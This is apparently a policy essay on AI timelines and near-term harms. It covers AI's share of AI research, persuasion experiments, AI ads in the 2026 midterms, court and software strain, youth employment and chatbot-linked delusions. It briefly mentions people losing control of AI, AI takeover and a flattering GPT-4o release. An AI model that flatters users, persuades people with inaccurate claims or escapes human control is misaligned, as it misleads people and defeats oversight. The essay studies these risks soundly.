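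Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise. They can practise coding because the internet holds an enormous record of the work itself, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. Biographies of presidents are easy to find, for instance, but no record exists of every step someone took to become president. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data they need.

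He considers three ways around the problem:

- *Learning from less data.* Alexander notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect inefficient learning that researchers can fix. Reed replies that even an extremely efficient learner gets nowhere when the relevant data doesn't exist.
- *Simulation.* An AI could generate its own practice problems. Reed replies that it would have no reliable way to grade its answers. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, comes into existence only when real people respond to a real offer.
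- *Learning on the job.* An isolated AI might invent a way of learning so fast that it mastered everything soon after release. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

Reed calls part of this a guess, and it has two weak points. The first is that leading AI companies are not isolated laboratories. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and Alexander asks how efficiently it would have to learn to get something useful from them. Reed could fairly respond that conversations seldom show whether the advice worked. Coding agents and other tools that carry out whole jobs probably give companies more of the feedback he has in mind.

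The second weak point is the exception he makes for code. He thinks AI does best where text is the work itself, as in programming, but this also describes much of hacking. An AI could become superhuman at breaking into computers without learning to run a company or win an election. Even if AI needs years of deployment to become fully superhuman, people might lose control of it before then.

If Reed is right, the official should expect a later *C*, which would lengthen the exposure window and strengthen the case for the anti-deception grant. But this requires rejecting the short timeline, and the reply was supposed to work even if the short timeline was correct. Reed's argument also links quantities that the model treats as separate. If AI improves through use, fast adoption brings both near-term harms and superhuman AI sooner, and the two changes partly cancel out.

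### How much AI research AI already does

Alexander's reply and Reed's argument both assume that AI research will be automated, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. Its November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reports that success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

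These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also changed over the period. If researchers learned over the summer to stop giving agents tasks that were too hard for them, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in ability.

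Agents are also further from finishing whole projects than their success rate on single tasks suggests. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and any failure stops the work. Agents would finish about 2% of such projects unaided. In March, when the success rate was 23% per task, they would have finished 0.06%. Nearly all such projects therefore still need people, but doubling the success rate on each task makes unaided completion 32 times as likely. Real tasks don't fail independently, and agents can often try again, so these figures are only illustrative.

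Reports from inside OpenAI fit this mixed picture. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment. When asked about particular ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people with them, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would have traded 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but it suggests that respondents found the agents useful.

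Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. If that 26% had taken people no time and everything else had taken as long as before, the work overall would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

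The outside assessment of Anthropic, which gave the AI Futures Project its main evidence in November, adds some support. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated acceleration falls from about two times to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

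The figures give good support to Alexander's claim that AI companies adopt their own technology quickly. At list prices, the value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400, although a switch to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. Few hospitals or law firms are likely to have changed their habits that fast. The figures also make Narayanan and Kapoor's position harder to defend. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, and they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved it.

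Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation's role in AI research to grow gradually, and it has, as the share of automated tasks has risen without any single moment of breakthrough. Alexander accepts the word "gradual" but compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous yet too steep to ski.

The figures also neither support nor undermine Reed's main claim. Agents that monitor training runs are doing the kind of work he expects AI to master first, and their success doesn't show how well they would negotiate a contract. All of this evidence concerns *C*. An official who reads it should probably expect superhuman AI sooner, but it doesn't measure how long such an AI would take to do harm once it existed.

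### Whether near-term harms need institutions

The reply also works only if *M* is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of slow diffusion comes from institutions that still use decades-old statistics to make decisions about individuals. If near-term harms mainly came from institutions like these, *M* would be large and the exposure window would be short.

Alexander thinks these examples belong to the 2010s. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the tool to its records, and train its doctors. A doctor can now ask a chatbot about a treatment plan between patients. Alexander cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 12% asked for a second opinion. The questions presumably differed and both surveys are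 old, but both show that doctors were using chatbots without waiting for a hospital to install anything.

Deception needs even less cooperation than this. A fraudster who clones a voice needs a tool and some telephone numbers. Nobody has to approve the purchase, and the victim doesn't have to adopt AI. Safety rules, staff training and legal liability slow down careful organisations, but criminals ignore them, so the obstacles that delay useful applications may hardly delay fraud.

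Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, need the user's consent but not an institution's, so someone can download one today and use it every day. Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that social effects are hard to predict, write that the prevalence of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a harm they link to chatbots that flatter their users. These examples also show that, for some harms, *M* was shorter than the time observers needed to anticipate them.

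Automated welfare decisions are at the opposite extreme. Before an AI can decide who receives housing support, an agency typically has to establish that the law allows it, choose a supplier, connect the system to its records, train staff, and set up an appeals process. Any of these steps can take a year. Once installed, though, the system applies to every claimant in the agency's area, and removing it may take just as long.

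Staff can also bring AI into public decisions without any of these steps. A caseworker with a backlog could paste a file into a chatbot and copy out its recommendation. Alexander gives a possible example from much higher in government. In 2025 the US government announced tariff rates that matched what four popular chatbots suggested when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI to set the rates, and nobody outside it can be sure whether it did. Informal use like this could spread as fast as companion apps, and an agency that had never bought an AI system might not know that its staff relied on one.

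| Harm | Who has to adopt AI | What causes delay | When the first people suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | Fraudsters | Very little | Already |
| Dependence on companion apps | Individual users | Forming a habit | Already |
| Officials copying a chatbot's advice | Individual staff | Very little | Within months, perhaps already |
| Fully automated welfare decisions | A public agency | Law, purchasing, records, appeals | After several years |

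The dates in the table are rough judgments, and easy access to a tool doesn't guarantee quick harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections imminently, but this had not happened by September 2025, although the tools were widely available. They add that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. An official who estimates *M* from a tool's release date could make the same mistake.

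The table also dates harm to the first individuals, while the reply is about the deterioration of social systems. A scammer with a cloned voice can rob a pensioner in an afternoon, but it would take a great many such frauds for people to stop trusting telephone calls. Someone can become dependent on a companion app within weeks, but any effect on how a generation forms friendships would take years to develop. So the same harm can have a much larger value of *M* for society than for its victims.

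This difference matters a good deal when timelines are short. Suppose that fraud harms individuals after six months but damages public trust only after four years, and that superhuman AI arrives in two. If takeoff harm begins five years after that, fraud will have been harming individuals for 6.5 years by then and damaging trust for 3. If takeoff harm is immediate, fraud still harms individuals for 1.5 years beforehand, but takeoff comes before any damage to trust. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for preventing particular frauds than for protecting social systems, unless those systems deteriorate quickly or have already begun to.

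The official can use the model without settling the dispute about *K*. Let *q* be the probability that takeoff harm comes immediately after superhuman AI, and assume that otherwise it comes five years later. If superhuman AI is two years away, a harm with a lag of six months has an expected window of 1.5*q* + 6.5(1 − *q*), or 6.5 − 5*q* years. At even odds, that is 4 years. For automated welfare decisions, which have a lag of five years, the expected window is 2(1 − *q*) years, or 1 year at even odds. If the official is 90% sure that takeoff harm will be immediate, the first window falls to 2 years and the second to about ten weeks.

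On these numbers, a funder with a short timeline has much more reason to support work on fraud than on welfare software. Setting conditions on welfare software could still be worth funding, because the best time to do it is before an agency buys the software. Rules about appeals and human review would take little work to write in 2027, and they would matter for as long as the agency kept the software.

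## What AI has done to social systems so far

The exposure window model did not specify how fast social systems deteriorate once AI has begun to hurt individuals. In the roughly four years that people have had public chatbots, there has been a lot of evidence of extra strain on elections, courts and other institutions, but there is much less evidence on whether these institutions have become worse at their work.

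### A test for degradation

A social system degrades when it becomes worse at its job and stays worse. A court's job, for example, is to decide disputes correctly and within a reasonable time. A court has degraded if it starts getting more cases wrong, or taking much longer to decide them, and doesn't recover.

This test leaves out harm to individuals, such as a pensioner losing money to a voice-cloning scam, if the bank and the telephone system still work as well as before. It also leaves out changes that people merely dislike. Judges may hate reading complaints written by chatbots, but the court has not degraded if they still decide those cases as quickly and as well as before.

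The test has two drawbacks. It is slow, because nobody can tell whether a decline is lasting until the system has had time to recover. So four years without proof of degradation is less reassuring than it sounds. The test also requires data that few people collect. Most published figures measure what goes into a system, such as filings, papers or advertisements, but a system that receives twice as much work may still do it well.

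### Persuasion experiments

An election is meant to let voters choose with a fair idea of what the candidates stand for, and to produce a result the losers accept. AI could undermine this by spreading convincing falsehoods or by leading people to give up on knowing what is true.

Chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to act,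 for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults | Agreement with a political opinion, on a 100-point scale | 9.4 points on average |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 US citizens | Stated vote if the election were today | 2–3 percentage points |
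| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Adults in each country | Stated vote if the election were today | 6–10 percentage points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 UK adults | Signing a petition | 12.8 points in one study, 19.7 in another |

A shift of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale means people agreed somewhat more strongly on average, which could happen even if few of them switched sides. The voting figures compare people who talked to opposing chatbots. If both parties had equally good chatbots talking to the same voters, much of the effect would presumably cancel out.

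When the 2025 team went back to participants after a month, 36–42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. Conversation was also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which suggests that an ordinary AI-made advertisement is less persuasive than a chatbot.

The most worrying result for public debate is that models persuaded best when they packed a conversation with factual claims, but those claims were then less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. They estimated that a chatbot set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.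 A campaign could therefore spread a lot of misinformation just by choosing the chatbot that won the most people over. It wouldn't need an expensive one, since extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

Changing opinions turned out to be quite different from changing behaviour. In the petition experiments, the chatbots that shifted opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the United States, where a chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by two or three points among people on the side it argued for and had no clear effect on the other side. If this holds outside experiments, AI may affect turnout more than it converts opponents. Parties have always mobilised their own supporters, so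 this alone would not count as degradation.

Researchers measured all these effects under unusual conditions. Both British teams paid their participants, who spent seven to nine minutes on average talking politics with an AI. In the election experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Few voters are likely to volunteer for such a conversation. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that volunteers hold two-way text conversations that measurably affect voters' behaviour. A campaign could use chatbots in those conversations. In the same research, AI was more persuasive in text than groups that included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

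Voters may be able to defend themselves against AI persuasion with fairly little effort. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which randomly chosen participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. The warning gave some protection, but people might stop noticing it if they saw it every day, as they do with cookie notices.

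### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns used AI heavily in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. They were backed by more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, and more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total had reached $187 million by the end of the campaign, by one count, and that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads.

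These figures are less dramatic than they look. Campaigns spent the $187 million promoting the ads, and without AI they would probably have spent much of it promoting ordinary ones. The count of 220 includes videos in which AI merely replaced stock footage of a handshake, but it also includes fabrications. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

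*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, and notes that Republicans suffered heavy losses at all levels. But these results can't establish that the ads had no effect. Without the ads, Republicans might have lost by more, and Talarico might have won by more. A better test would be to show the ads only in randomly chosen areas and compare the votes there with those elsewhere.

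Damage to trust could matter more than lost votes, because distrust might outlast the ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say, "I don't know what to believe anymore". He also expects candidates to spend more time correcting fabrications and less explaining their plans. Both fears are reasonable, but they aren't measurements. Evidence of degradation would show, for example, that voters had become worse at stating candidates' positions, or had begun to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and that this continued after the campaign. The spending and disclosure figures don't measure this.

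The experiments and the midterms show that AI could damage elections and that campaigns are willing to use it, but not that American elections now work less well.

### When writing becomes cheap

Many institutions have relied, often without planning to, on the effort of writing a submission to limit how many they receive. A mathematical paper, a legal brief or a report of a software flaw used to take hours or weeks to write, so people seldom bothered unless they had something serious to submit. AI has greatly reduced that effort, but somebody still has to read each submission, and a plausible but wrong document can take longer to check than an obviously bad one.

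For example, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. The public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665 in November 2026. If total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get slightly less than half as much time as before.

The conference's programme committee had anticipated this. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make every submission public under its authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. The video is a sensible replacement for the old filter, because an author who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to explain it.

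A doubling of submissions isn't necessarily bad, since AI now proves important theorems and some of the extra papers may be excellent. It matters more whether the conference still picks the better papers, which a submission count can't show but organisers could measure. In 2014 the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which made different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. If STOC ran the same experiment every few years and disagreement kept rising, that would be good evidence of degradation.

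Courts have a similar problem with invented citations. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By late 2025 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. The database includes only cases where someone noticed the invention, so it can't show how many false citations went undetected, and it has grown partly because people are checking more carefully.

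A false citation takes up the time of the court and the other side even when they catch it, and courts are also dealing with a rise in people suing without a lawyer. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings with serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes. These corrections are evidence against degradation, but they depended on lawyers who were able to check the rulings. If neither side had had a lawyer, the mistakes might have gone unnoticed. To find out whether courts have degraded, researchers would need to track how long cases take and how often appeal courts overturn rulings because of false material.

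The increase has been larger in software maintenance. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that people recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Because the exploited share held steady while the total roughly doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 (1.4% of fewer than 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). Most of the newly recorded flaws were presumably in the software already, though, and finding them is the first step towards fixing them. Software will become safer if maintainers keep up, but if they fall behind, the public record gives attackers a long list of targets. The speed at which maintainers fix serious flaws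 would therefore be a better measure of degradation than either the total or the exploited share.

The small software project curl has received both useful and useless security reports made with AI. Its tool for transferring data is part of an enormous number of devices. In January 2026 its leader, the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg, ended its payments for security reports after people sent a stream of worthless ones written by AI. But a few months earlier, a researcher using AI tools had sent him a list of problems that led to about fifty fixes. A filter that rejected AI-written reports would have lost those fixes.

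### Whether AI destroys institutions from within

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the most sweeping claim about institutions, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They define an institution as the shared norms and roles of a field like law or medicine, which particular courts and hospitals put into practice. They argue that ordinary use of AI, including well-intentioned use, damages institutions in three ways.

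AI weakens expertise. Staff who hand their work to a machine lose practice and stop passing on what they know to their successors. AI also cuts decision-making short. If an insurer uses an AI filter to reject medical bills, a patient may learn only that the price has gone up, and nobody at the insurer has to defend the reason. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile attack because he suspected a false alarm. They doubt that an AI in his position would have defied the rules. Finally, AI isolates people. Workers who spend their day with a flattering chatbot get less practice at dealing with disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a survey in which 42% of workers who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy.

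The cases above only partly fit this account. At STOC and curl, the trouble came from outsiders who used AI to submit more material, and much of the strain on courts has the same source. Hartzog and Silbey mention in passing that AI can overwhelm a system's resources, but they don't count this among their three mechanisms. They also predict that institutions using AI will become rigid, but STOC and curl changed their rules quickly. Both are small and can act alone, though, and a court system that needs new legislation may be much slower.

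The two withdrawn rulings are a better fit because court staff used AI for work that requires legal judgment. Elsa, a tool at the US Food and Drug Administration, is also a better fit. According to reports that Hartzog and Silbey cite, it has invented studies while helping staff with drug approvals.

The claim about expertise also has some direct support from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have come to rely on the AI. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

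The result also shows why a loss of skill isn't the same as degradation. If doctors find more growths with AI than they used to find alone, the hospital is doing its job better, even though its doctors have become worse at working unaided. The hospital has also become more fragile, because a fault in the AI would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. Hartzog and Silbey count the loss of skill as damage when the AI is right, and the work of correcting its mistakes as damage when it is wrong. Because they count damage in either case, their argument is hard to test, and it leaves out whatever the institution gains.

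According to Jotwell, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argued that Hartzog and Silbey compare flawed AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. By the test for degradation, a court that hears more good claims from such people may have improved, even if it is busier.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for Jotwell, thought this objection somewhat beside the point, but he noted that trust in institutions had already been falling for years and that their members had become less willing to accept established roles. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters objected to a decision by the separate opinion section and the section's editor lost his job. Horwitz suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already under way. If so, a further fall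 in trust after 2022 would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to compare institutions that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions were fragile and ineffective before AI. Horwitz reads them as arguing that the threat is severe and irreversible enough to call for precaution, whereas Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. If the harm is irreversible, a test that waits for a lasting decline in institutions may detect it too late. That is a good reason to be careful about handing AI decisions that would be hard to take back. The mechanisms Hartzog and Silbey propose are plausible, and the colonoscopy result deserves follow-up in other professions, but the evidence falls well short of showing that AI will destroy institutions.

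### Young workers

A labour market has to turn beginners into experienced workers. If employers stopped hiring beginners because AI could do the work, they would save money at first but run short of experienced staff some years later.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found signs that hiring may have begun to change, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms. But the study was not an experiment, and the period also included rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, which may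 have hit beginners in these occupations hardest.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The data end in 2024, before AI agents became capable of long tasks.

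The two results conflict less than they appear to. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a hypothetical 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment there by only about 1%. A serious change for beginners could therefore barely affect the average for all workers. Also, the Danish records covered people who already had jobs, so graduates who were never hired would not appear among the chatbot users. Differences between the two countries may matter as well.

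Later research supports the idea that the change comes through hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, examined CVs and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for staff to integrate it. After early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Firms that advertise such jobs differ from others in many ways, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, however, reported no effect on employment at their own firms, though the typical firm may differ from the early adopters.

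A graduate who can't find a first job is harmed immediately. The labour market as a whole degrades only if the occupation later lacks people with the skills it needs, which will take years to show. By then, AI might do enough of the senior work that fewer experienced people are needed. The payroll data are an early warning and give some reason to track how many juniors move up into harder work and how well they do it.

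### Companions and delusions

Some chatbot users have developed delusions or become dependent on a chatbot for company. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. People normally hear fluent, responsive language only from other people, so they tend to sense a mind behind it. Knowing that the speaker is a computer may not prevent this. Researchers noticed the effect with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and today's systems can keep up the impression for much longer. If a chatbot also agrees with whatever the user believes, it may steadily encourage the false beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality.

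The scale is difficult to judge. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. If the first rate still held in September 2026, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill, since some would have had an episode anyway and people in distress may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI also used its own methods to produce the estimates and warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect.

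*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, came closer to testing cause and effect. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and to spend less time with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, and every group used ChatGPT. Heavy use may cause loneliness, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both may be true.

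Hartzog and Silbey's claim about isolation depends on evidence of this kind. Horwitz calls it probably the most indisputable of their three charges, which seems too confident. Showing that chatbots have weakened friendship or community would require evidence that their users end up with fewer or worse relationships, and that this lasts for years. Most existing studies follow individuals for weeks. The cases of delusion are serious enough to justify safeguards whether or not society as a whole is lonelier.

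These harms can also change quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Each decision changed the behaviour of a product with hundreds of millions of users. A harm that depends on one company's design choices may be unusually easy to reduce, if the company notices it and is willing to act.

### The record of prediction

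Few people writing about AI in 2021 predicted its progress as well as Daniel Kokotajlo. That August, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He anticipated training runs costing over $100 million and models that work through problems step by step before answering. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human opponents in 2022.

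Kokotajlo's account of society was much less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories, including one for the Western left and one for the Western right. Americans on both sides still use many of the same platforms, and AI censorship doesn't separate them in the way he described, though people do disagree bitterly online and political content often reaches mainly those who already agree with it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo conceded the general point in a podcast discussion with one of them. His concession matters because they are his opponents in this debate and might have judged him harshly.

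Kokotajlo's correct predictions also extended beyond technology to government policy. He foresaw wide-ranging controls on AI chip exports. These may have been easier to predict than the effect of propaganda on public debate, because they depended on a small number of governments with an obvious motive. The effect of propaganda depends on how millions of people respond to it, and on how platforms and rival campaigns respond in turn.

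In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that AI had not manipulated elections. Fourteen months later, campaigns had spent $187 million on AI advertising. The advertising may have changed few votes, but it shows how quickly a statement that a risk has not appeared can go out of date. Chatbot-related delusions surprised most observers even though people had known about the ELIZA effect for decades, and researchers did not foresee who would suffer or how many.

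One forecaster's essay and a few well-known surprises give some reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will soon wreck public debate or the courts, though the sample is small and people remember striking mistakes better than dull successes. Kokotajlo knew a great deal about where the technology was going, but this didn't help him much in predicting its effects on society. An official who trusts the AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI abilities shouldn't give its social forecasts the same weight.

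The same reasoning counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the social effects of AI three to five years from now are "anyone's guess", even if AI itself stops improving. Yet when asked what the world will look like in 2027, they reply that it will be pretty much like 2025. They could defend both statements, since most of daily life changes little in two years. But "pretty much like 2025" could describe a world with flooded courts and hundreds of thousands of distressed chatbot users, because most people would never notice either. The forecast is too broad to help the official judge whether a particular institution will hold up.

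Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted. For the official, this makes grants that help with many kinds of harm look better than grants built around one prediction. A programme to counter fake videos on the eve of an election may be of little use if the harm takes another form. Extra court staff who can check any suspicious document would help with invented citations now and with other kinds of false document later. It would also cost little to measure regularly how long cases take and how often courts have to correct their rulings, and without those measurements nobody will be able to tell a lasting decline from a bad year.

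## Whether damage done beforehand affects the transition and its aftermath

Suppose AI makes courts slower and public debate worse in the years before superhuman AI arrives. That damage hurts people at the time, such as a tenant who waits an extra year for a ruling. It could also make the transition to superhuman AI go worse, for example if judges are too busy to stop a company that is ignoring a safety law. And it could last after the transition, if people still depend on courts and the courts haven't recovered.

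Under the undercutting argument, the harm people suffer before the transition counts, but the reset premise rules out counting any damage that would last into the world afterwards. People who accept that premise can still care about how damage affects the transition. For instance, they might fund work to improve how governments make decisions if they thought it would make the transition safer, but they would not count better government in the decades that followed as a benefit of that work.

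### Reforms that outlasted the Industrial Revolution

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The reset premise, that such a change would erase the effects of earlier damage, doesn't follow from this definition. Many countries, religions and political systems from before the Industrial Revolution lasted long after it. People who campaigned early for democracy or against slavery probably did lasting good, and they could have predicted this without knowing anything about steam engines. A forecast of where industry would grow would still have helped them concentrate on the countries that were about to become powerful.

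The researcher who raised this objection thought the reset premise was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true. That uncertainty matters because, in the earlier example, shortening the timeline from fifteen years to three cut a programme's value by four-fifths if a reset was certain and by about half if there was none. At even odds of a reset, the value falls by three-fifths, from 200 units to 80.

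The British campaign against the slave trade may be an unrepresentative example, because people remember the campaigns that succeeded and many others left no trace. And because it grew in the 1780s, when industrialisation had already begun, it is better evidence that a reform made during a long transition can survive it than that one made beforehand can.

The best reply is that superhuman AI may break continuity far more sharply than the Industrial Revolution did. Throughout the Industrial Revolution, factories needed workers, armies needed soldiers and governments needed taxpayers. The right to vote probably lasted partly because powerful people still needed those who had won it. If AI could do all of that work, powerful people would no longer need those voters. The change might also take a few years instead of several generations, leaving institutions little time to adapt.

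This reply is strong, but a sharper break could also make earlier conditions matter more. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives railway gauges as an example of how early choices persist. An 1846 law settled the gauge of Britain's railways. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. Changing the track was very expensive once companies had laid it. Superhuman AI might similarly let whoever holds power at the time keep it, and the condition of courts and elections then could matter for centuries.

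So the reset premise is most plausible if AI kills everyone, or if well-behaved AI repairs most of the damage under broad human control. It is least plausible if a small group uses AI to entrench itself. Two Forethought researchers put the risk of such extreme concentration of power at roughly 14–25% if AI does not take over. Someone who accepts those guesses has a reason to protect the institutions that could stop such a group, even if they expect short timelines.

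### How a weakened society could mishandle the transition

Damage could also matter by making a takeover or another catastrophe more likely. Each account of how this might happen describes a chain of causes, and the account is no more certain than its least certain step.

#### Poorer collective reasoning

One forecaster described such a chain of events in 2020, before chatbots were very capable. In that scenario, AI makes persuasion cheaper and more effective. People use it on their opponents, and on themselves to become more committed to what they already believe. Political and religious factions then become harder to reason with, and society gets slower at noticing and solving problems, including those with AI safety.

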